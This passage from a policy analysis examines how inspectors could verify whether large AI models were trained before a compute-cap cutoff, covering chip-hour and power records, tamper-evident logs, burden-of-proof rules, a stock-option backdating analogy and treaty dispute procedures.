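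The training time also depends on the number format. The H100's speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and chips typically run about twice as fast in 8-bit. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so a developer who trained in 8-bit might have needed about half the time. The conclusion about the chips that arrived in December, for example, holds only for 16-bit training.

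Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty of their estimates. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes this as a duty to keep records of the method. If a provider recorded its chip count and utilization in the autumn and can prove when it did so, it can't switch to more convenient figures the following summer.

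### Inference, failed runs and other people's chips

Chips also run finished models for customers, which is called inference. If half of the 25,000 chips ran inference for the whole 300 days, only 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP was left for training. That is too little for two of the claimed models, even with the full 30 percent margin. But the inspector has to know how the developer divided the chips between training and inference. Erben and colleagues note that when several programs share a chip, operators can't measure each program's utilization. If a log records only that a chip was busy, the inspector can't use it to tell whether the developer's claim about those hours is true.

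Failed runs cause a similar problem. The European Commission's count of training compute leaves out testing, as well as experiments that contribute only lessons for the researchers. This makes sense for judging a model, but the excluded work still uses chips, so an honest company's released models will account for only part of its chip use. A run abandoned after 100 days also leaves much the same trace in the chip-hours as a run that succeeded. To connect the hours with a particular model, the inspector needs hashes of the weights from that time, such as timestamped hashes of checkpoints.

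A developer whose own chips were busy may say that it rented others. The inspector can check this with an independent cloud company, but confirmation is weaker evidence if the two firms are closely integrated or belong to the same group. A developer might also have split the run among several cloud companies, none of which saw all of it. European regulators face a further obstacle because about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues.

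Finally, the developer may say that it used chips officials didn't know about. This could be true, because nobody had a duty to declare chips before the cutoff. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organization RAND, assumes a price of $30,000 per H100. At that price, 25,000 chips cost $750 million. A company that spent that much should have invoices, bank transfers and delivery papers. If it has none, the inspector has good reason to disbelieve the story.

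### Who holds the records

The developer has the most detailed records and the strongest motive to change them. Other firms know less about the run but usually have less to gain from a false date.

| Holder | What its records can show | Could it alter them alone? | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which jobs ran on which chips, for how long and at what utilization | Yes, unless outsiders hold copies or hashes | Whether the entries are true |
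| Cloud company | How many chips a customer rented and when | Its own copy, but not the customer's invoices or the bank's payment records | What the customer computed |
| Chip maker | When it delivered the chips and to whom | Its own copy, but not the buyer's or the shipper's | Whether and how anyone used them |
| Electricity supplier | How much power the site drew and when | Its own copy, but not meters or bills held by others | Whether the chips were training a model or running one |

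Training a large model uses a lot of electricity, so the site's power bills are a useful check. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100 chips with about 10 megawatts. At that ratio, the cluster in the example draws 25 megawatts, and its 117-day run uses about 70 gigawatt-hours. If the site's bills for the autumn show an average of 3 megawatts, the run did not take place there. If they show 25 megawatts, the chips were running, but they may have been serving customers instead of training the model.

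Many records of compute use already exist. Cloud companies collect data on customers' use for billing and performance monitoring. They can also see how the chips are connected, and tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for several months suggest a training run. Erben and colleagues expect every major developer to track its compute spending closely because so much money is at stake. The AI Act also requires documentation of a model's training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy consumption.

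Records of individual chips are harder to manage. With 100,000 chips, a hardware failure occurs about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run instead. Averages are enough to calculate training compute but are poor evidence for a date, because an average over 117 days doesn't show whether half the chips were doing something else in the third week.

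Tax rules generally require companies to keep invoices for several years, so bills for chips and electricity should often outlast a dispute. Companies usually don't have to keep detailed utilization logs, and may delete them once they have no technical use. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might store sensitive data from a model's users for only a few days if checks find nothing wrong. That suits continuous monitoring, but an inspectorate that challenges a training date two years later needs the old logs. A government that announces a cap could order developers and cloud companies to preserve all their compute logs from the preceding year.

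### Logs that reveal later changes

A compute log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter it later without leaving a sign. One simple design links the entries by their hashes, like the timestamp chains described earlier, and the operator sends the latest hash to an outside body every hour. If somebody later inserts a 117-day run into the previous autumn, every hash from September onward changes and no longer matches the outside body's copies. A year of hourly hashes takes up less than 300 kilobytes.

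Like a timestamp, the hash can't show that an entry was true when the operator made it, so the inspectorate has to compare the log with records that other people hold. If the log lists 25,000 chips as training in October, the electricity meter should show the power they used, the delivery papers should show that the chips had arrived, and the cloud company's bills should cover the same weeks.

Developers that kept only ordinary logs could still hash all of them on the day of the cutoff. This wouldn't correct existing errors, but nobody could later add a run to the logs without changing the hash. A developer that backdated a model after the cutoff would have to fit its training run into gaps already in the logs.

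### Accounting for every chip after the cutoff

If inspectors monitor all large clusters from the cutoff onward, a later training run must either appear in the logs as training or leave chip-hours that the declared work doesn't account for, even if the owner claims the model is older. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, a data centre keeps a record of what its chips do, inspectors verify the entries, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

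Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check whether the chips' activity fits the declared work. Inspectors can count active chip-hours with electricity meters and compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken. They can estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, although one reading may fit several kinds of work, and chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Or they can check whether the pattern of power use and data traffic over time matches the declared work. Inspectors also have to confirm that the declared work took place, for example by re-running samples of it.

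When inspectors check a claimed date from before the cutoff, assuming high utilization favours the developer, because the run then needs fewer hours. For the period after the cutoff, the same assumption works against the developer, because the declared work then accounts for fewer hours and leaves more for a possible secret run. An honest company with inefficient software could look guilty, so Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilization that developers can achieve in practice and helping slower ones to reach it.

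Inspectors need more precise accounts of chip use to rule out smaller runs. Over the first 200 days, the 25,000 chips provide 120 million chip-hours. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP at 60 percent utilization would use 47 million of them, so inspectors could rule it out by explaining 61 percent of the hours. To rule out a run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to explain 99.6 percent. Baker and colleagues say that outside sensors are too imprecise for cases where small amounts of undeclared use matter. Such sensors might therefore expose the most valuable backdated models but miss runs several times over the cap.

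Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so inspectors would also have to total the unexplained hours across all the sites that could have cooperated. Twenty such sites, each with 10 percent of its hours unexplained, would accumulate enough unexplained chip time in about 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization.

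The monitoring also has to start on time, since the MIRI draft allows 120 days for chip registration, three days longer than the run in the example. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras on site immediately. The cameras would show that the chips stayed where they were but not what they computed, so operators would need to preserve their own logs from the first day.

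### Chips that nobody declared

This accounting doesn't cover hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI on 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located facilities containing 15 percent of them and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The search covered only large sites, so a determined inspectorate would probably find many more. Still, the 25,000 chips in the example are about 0.1 percent of the total.

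Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment, and may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 10 megawatts, would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, but only three days for 10^24. A cluster of 1,000 chips would draw about 1 megawatt and pass the cap in a month. Searching for hidden clusters is therefore better for catching very large backdated models than for enforcing the cap.

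Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation falls. They are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If every new chip is tracked, inspectors have to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts.

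### What inspectors could use now

For declared runs, the easiest step is to compare the estimates that developers already have to produce. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible under European law but concede that it wouldn't detect fraud if all the false figures agreed. Using cloud companies' data is technically feasible but legally harder, so they suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm what they rented. An honest owner of an old model would have good reason to do so.

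The more precise tools will take longer to develop. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, think that states could eventually verify large-scale chip use in several independent ways. But until researchers make substantial progress, they expect a determined state to be able to evade both outside sensors and the security features built into chips. Accurate measurement might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. The chips' own security features probably have flaws that can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Their paper has not yet had formal peer review, but Scher and Thiergart also doubt that most methods would withstand deliberate deception by a state.

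Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes need the least preparation. Sensors can't show what a cluster did before they were installed, but people who worked there may remember. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and many of them would know roughly when the main run took place. A company or state would be harder to expose if it restricted the work to a few loyal employees, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

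## Who must prove the date, and what happens to unproven models

Some owners of large models will have no register entry or outside record of when training took place, but some of these models will have been trained before the cutoff. The law therefore needs a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under an exempt-by-default rule, a model above the cap is lawful unless the inspectorate shows that its owner trained it after the cutoff. Under a covered-by-default rule, it is unlawful unless its owner shows that the weights existed by the cutoff.

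### The arguments for each rule

The case for exempting models by default has four premises. Most claims that a model predates the cap will be true, because nearly every large model in the first months after the cap will have been trained under the old law. Developers had no duty to keep dated records. A wrong refusal takes a lawful product away from its owner and customers. An inspectorate with legal powers can investigate more effectively than a company can prove its own innocence.

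The second and third premises are sound, but the first weakens with time. The number of genuine old models is fixed at the cutoff, and most honest owners will come forward early, but people can make false claims for as long as the cap lasts. A claim that first appears five years later therefore deserves more suspicion than one from the first week. The fourth premise is wrong in the cases that matter most. For example, the inspectorate may have nothing to find if a new model was trained only on old data, so the rule would catch only careless cheats.

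The case for covering models by default starts from how little work proof takes, about half an hour of hashing for a large model. An owner who skipped such a quick and valuable step probably had no old model to register. The last premise is that a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong exemption. The inspectorate can let a lawful model back into use, but it can't recall one whose owner has already sold copies or used it to train other models.

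A missing entry is strong evidence against a large AI company with a legal department but weak evidence against a firm that had never heard of the register. The last premise holds only if the owner of a refused model may store it instead of deleting it.

Covering models by default is the better rule for a cap, but it needs two safeguards. The inspectorate has to tell developers about the deadline, and losing the exemption must not count as a finding of guilt. A developer who cannot prove a model's age should have to stop using it, but should be punished for breaking the cap only if there is positive evidence that the training took place after the cutoff. Similarly, customs officers hold goods that arrive without papers but don't charge the traveller with smuggling.

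### Four hard cases

The two rules give different results for most models that nobody entered in the register.

| Model with no register entry | Exempt by default | Covered by default |
|---|---|---|
| A lab lost the logs of its training run | Exempt | Covered, unless outsiders' records date the weights |
| A small developer had not heard of the register | Exempt | Covered until a late claim succeeds |
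| An army trained the model in secret | Exempt, unless evidence of the true date leaks out | Covered |
| The developer published the weights before the cutoff | Exempt | Exempt, because public copies prove the date |

A lab that registered its weights can still date them without its logs, but an unregistered lab has to rely on outsiders. If it sold access to the model before the cutoff, some customers may have saved the answers. Inspectors could run the same requests through the weights and measure how probable those answers are under the model. A close match on many long answers would be good evidence that the same model, or a very similar one, already existed. The answers would have to come from the customers' own dated files, because the lab could generate new ones. This method is not available to a lab that never let anyone else use its model.

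Few small developers will have trained a powerful model from scratch. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 100 H100 chips almost ten months at 40 percent utilization. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100 cost about $3 million. Chip suppliers or cloud companies know which small developers have this much computing power, so an inspectorate could write to each of them before the cutoff. Most small firms with a powerful model will have fine-tuned someone else's. If the original is on the register and the fine-tuning used far less than 10^23 FLOP, the firm can declare the change late and stay within the allowance, even if the inspectorate counts all the fine-tuning compute.

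Exempting the military model by default would be close to having no cap. A government could reveal a model at any time and claim it had been secret for years. No customers could contradict the claim, and the power bills would be classified. Article VII of the MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Its drafters concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A register can accommodate this secrecy better than an inspection, because a government could commit to a secret model by registering a salted hash. A government that declined to register even a hash would have a poor case for an exemption later.

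For a model with public weights, the owner shouldn't have to do anything. Courts take "judicial notice" of facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, without requiring anyone to prove them. An inspectorate could do the same when unconnected people hold identical copies with dated download records. It would still have to identify the exact version, because a developer can replace the files behind a familiar name. If the covered-by-default rule had no exception for these models, thousands of people who had downloaded them would be breaking the law as soon as the cutoff passed.

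### What the MIRI draft presumes

The MIRI draft has no rule on who must prove a model's date, but it has several presumptions on related matters. The harshest, in Article II, is that unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. This presumption settles the developer's purpose once a breach is established, but not who must establish the breach, so the owner of an undated model can't be sure whether they must prove its date. Article XII allows states to act against a developer on "credible evidence", which is a lower standard than proof. The treaty should add that a missing date is not, on its own, credible evidence of a violation.

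The draft's rules on chips mostly place the burden on the owner. Broken chips count as working until the treaty's technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction. When inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how chips are being used, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between member states and denial for sales to outsiders. A developer who doesn't give officials enough access to the data for a monitored training run may be refused permission for it.

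If the rule for unverifiable chips also applied to models, an unproven model would be switched off, and the draft's general approach supports this. But the owner of a suspect chip can end the shutdown at any time by accepting better monitoring, because the doubt is about what the chip is doing now. Doubt about a model's training date concerns a past event that left no record, so even an honest owner may never be able to remove it, and the model could stay switched off permanently.

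An inspectorate could soften the consequences for an unproven model by letting the owner store it and return with new evidence at any time. It could also permit use inside a monitored facility for limited purposes, such as safety research or finishing existing customers' work. It should enforce the restriction by leaving the model off the list of approved models at monitored data centres, rather than relying on deletion, because nobody can prove that every copy of a file has gone. It should also stop the owner from using the model as the exempt parent of a derivative, since that would restore most of the lost privilege.

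### Late filing and the stock-option scandal

Stock option grants at American companies have let researchers test how well a filing deadline prevents false dates. A stock option lets an executive buy the company's shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares stood at $40 on 3 March and $52 on 1 April, a company that grants options on 1 April but dates them 3 March gives the executive a gain of $12 per share. Economists noticed that share prices tended to fall before the stated grant dates and rise after them. Backdating would explain this, but so would granting options just before announcing good news.

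Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?*, used a change in the law to separate the effect of backdating from that of granting options ahead of good news. Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant. After that date they had two business days, which left little room to choose a date in the past but did not stop anyone from granting options ahead of good news. Heron and Lie compared share prices around grants before and after the change, and sorted the later grants by how long the executive had taken to report them.

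The pattern was much weaker after the change. It disappeared for grants reported within one day, but persisted for those reported later and tended to grow with the delay. Heron and Lie concluded that backdating accounted for most of the pattern. In a 2009 follow-up, they estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23 percent of unscheduled grants made at the market price before the new deadline and 10 percent afterwards.

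The finding about delay applies well to a compute cap. It suggests that the inspectorate should trust a date less the longer an owner waits to report it, and should require more outside evidence for late claims. The two-day limit would not work for a compute cap. Share prices usually move little in two days, but 100,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilization perform 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, almost seven times the cap. A 30-day window would allow a run of 10^26 FLOP, so owners have to submit the hashes by the cutoff.

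The method used to detect backdated stock options wouldn't work for models either. Heron and Lie could compare many grants with public share prices that no company could rewrite. A cap would exempt perhaps a hundred models, and there is no daily public record to compare them with. Even for stock options, the pattern showed that backdating was common but didn't prove that any particular grant was backdated, since some companies do grant options on a lucky day by chance.

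### Who suffers from a short window, and what an amnesty should forgive

A deadline at the cutoff would mainly hurt honest owners who didn't know what they had. A company might find an old checkpoint on a forgotten drive, a liquidator might take over a bankrupt AI firm's files, or a university might have lost touch with the researcher who trained a model. Developers in countries whose governments have little contact with the inspectorate are also more likely to miss the announcement. Early notice and free registration would prevent many of these cases. The inspectorate could also let developers register whole archives under one hash, so they don't have to decide in advance which files matter.

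For the remaining cases, the inspectorate needs a procedure for late claims. It could store the model while it considers the claim, and require dated evidence from at least two unrelated outsiders, such as a customer and a cloud company. Charging a fee would be a poor way to discourage false claims, because a backdated model could be worth far more than any fee an honest small firm could afford.

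An amnesty goes further, because it forgives something that the authorities know or suspect to be wrong. CITES gave one to the ivory that dealers registered in Burundi and Singapore in 1986, which made that ivory legal to trade. A cap could instead spare developers from punishment if they admitted within a few months to a training run after the cutoff, but bar them from using the model. That would give violators a reason to come forward without increasing the number of exempt models, and would help inspectors learn how the run had escaped notice.

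An amnesty should also happen only once. If developers expect a second one in two years, they can train a model now and hope to have it legalized then. An inspectorate that keeps extending its deadline creates the same expectation.

### How separate pieces of evidence combine

Evidence about a late claim usually comes in pieces, none of which is conclusive. A standard method for combining them starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that the model is new before anyone looks at the evidence. For each piece, the inspector estimates how likely it would be if the model were new and how likely if it were old, then divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. If the pieces are independent, multiplying the prior odds by every likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds that the model is new after seeing all the evidence.

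Suppose one in ten late claims is false, so the prior odds that the model is new are 1 to 9. The inspector finds three pieces of evidence and estimates how common each would be among new models and among old ones.

| Finding | If the model is new | If the model is old | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has no dated checkpoints | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| The site's power bills for the autumn are too low for the run | 30% | 3% | 10 |
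| The model knows nothing about events after the cutoff | 70% | 98% | 0.7 |

The three ratios multiply to about 14, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 1.6 to 1, or a 61 percent chance that the model is new. Most of that increase comes from the power bills. The model's ignorance of recent news helps the developer only slightly. If only one late claim in a hundred were false, the same findings would give a 13 percent chance.

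Neither figure is close to certainty, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof. At either figure, this model would be exempt if the inspectorate exempts models by default and needs 95 percent confidence that a model is new, but covered if it covers models by default and needs 95 percent confidence that a model is old. The calculation is unnecessary for a model with a registered hash. For other models, it is more useful for showing which evidence matters than for reaching a verdict, because nobody has measured these rates for AI models.

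The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know the model's true age, learning one piece would not change what we expect of the others. A developer who deleted its checkpoints to save space probably deleted its logs too. Counting the missing checkpoints and the missing logs as separate signs of guilt would double the odds twice for a single decision to free up storage.

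### Why ten checks may amount to one

Repeated checks can make up for the weakness of each one. If each check has a 20 percent chance of catching a false claim, ten independent checks have an 89 percent chance of catching it at least once, because the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

Checks that use one developer's records don't combine in this way. A developer who invents an autumn training run will make the chip logs, the training transcript and the project's internal emails agree. Ten checks that compare these records with one another could all pass or fail together, in which case the chance of catching the false claim stays at 20 percent. If the ten checks were split evenly among the records of five unconnected holders, and the two checks on each holder's records always gave the same result, the chance would be 67 percent. The inspectorate therefore gains more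 from checking a new holder's records than from running another test on the same files.

False alarms add up too. If each check wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claims, ten independent checks will flag about 18 percent of them at least once. A single adverse result should therefore prompt further inquiry rather than settle the matter.

The 89 percent also assumes that a false claim has to pass all ten checks. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Ten tests on declared data centres do nothing to detect a model trained on undeclared chips. For this reason, they propose six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in the chips, devices outside them, and whistleblowers. Each full layer covers every route they identify, so a weakness in one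 need not expose the whole system.

### Disputes between states

When the developer is in another country, independent records are harder to find. A government can pressure the developer's electricity provider, cloud provider and bank at once, so a rival state may reasonably treat all the records from that country as if one party had written them. Records from outside that country, such as a foreign chip maker's delivery papers or a foreign customer's saved copies of the model's answers, are then much more valuable.

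A mismatch may also be an honest error. Suppose an American inspector hashes a Chinese company's model and the result isn't on the register. The model may be new, but the company may also have supplied the wrong file or saved the right one in a different format, or a disk may have corrupted a few bytes. If the company kept the hashes of all two million pieces from which it computed the registered root, about 64 megabytes of data, the inspector can compare them one by one with the hashes of the supplied file's pieces. A damaged disk would change only one or a few pieces, while a different format would probably change nearly all of them, and converting the file back would restore the match. If nearly every piece differs and no declared conversion explains it, an innocent error is much less likely.

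Checks that re-run a model's calculations will also fail occasionally because of hardware faults. The two sides could measure the fault rate in joint trials and agree on it in advance. At one fault per 1,000 comparisons, faults alone should produce about five mismatches in 5,000 comparisons, and seven would be unremarkable. Twenty or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million such checks. Without an agreed rate, a cheat could blame every mismatch on hardware, and a hostile state could claim a violation whenever a fault occurred.

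Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. The inspectorate could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks on a narrow point, demand that particular clusters pause, or impose partial penalties. The paper also notes that refusing to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself an offence. For models, the treaty would have to treat a developer who refuses to open a registered commitment differently from one who can't because they lost the salt. Neither has proved the model's age, but only the refusal should be an offence.

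If the model turns out to be new, the other state will want to know whether the company's government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest judging this by who reported the breach. A government should usually notice a large violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so a failure to report one suggests complicity. This inference is reasonable for a cluster of 100,000 chips but weak for a false date on a single file, which could deceive the company's own government as easily as a foreign one.

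The MIRI draft requires an accused state to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the maximum in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is enough time to compare hashes but far too short to re-run 5 percent of a large training run, which would take an inspectorate with 1,000 chips about two months. The treaty could keep the short deadline for questions about files and set a longer one for questions about how a developer trained the model, with the model switched off in the meantime.

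A harder problem is that the accused state may be able to block the inquiry. The draft's Executive Council can order an inspection of a suspected site only if all its members agree. Its initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own soil. The draft partly compensates by having the two countries run separate verification efforts and by giving both everything the technical body learns.

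### If nobody trusts the keeper of the register

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would be the natural choice to keep a model register, since it already receives the chip registers. The Executive Council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, for four years, with a second term possible. The council can recall the Director-General, and each council member can veto the body's decisions.

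A better keeper would be hard to find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside oversight, but that it can be hard to identify a third-party auditor everyone trusts. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks many countries as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

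The register needs less trust than most such bodies because its main task is to preserve a list. Once every member state has signed and copied the root, a dishonest keeper can't add or remove an entry without the list failing to match it. The keeper could still refuse a rival's filing in the last hour or claim that it never arrived. Developers could guard against this by sending their hashes to several member states and collecting a signed receipt from each.

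Judgement is harder to share than storage because somebody has to decide whether a late claim is convincing, whether a mismatch is a fault, and whether an altered model still descends from a registered one. On a panel with one American and one Chinese member, the burden of proof would decide every tied vote. If models were exempt by default, each country could protect its own companies by voting for them. A default of coverage would let either country shut down the other's unregistered models by voting against them, perhaps for commercial reasons. Covering models by default therefore needs a panel that can't deadlock, such as one with a third member whom both sides accept or who is drawn by lot from an agreed list.

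To examine secret weights, the panel would also need a mutually trusted facility like those proposed for re-running training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard jointly. The treaty must also provide for members that leave. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, which is long enough for the remaining states to check their copies of the register and open any disputed entries while the departing state still has a duty to cooperate.
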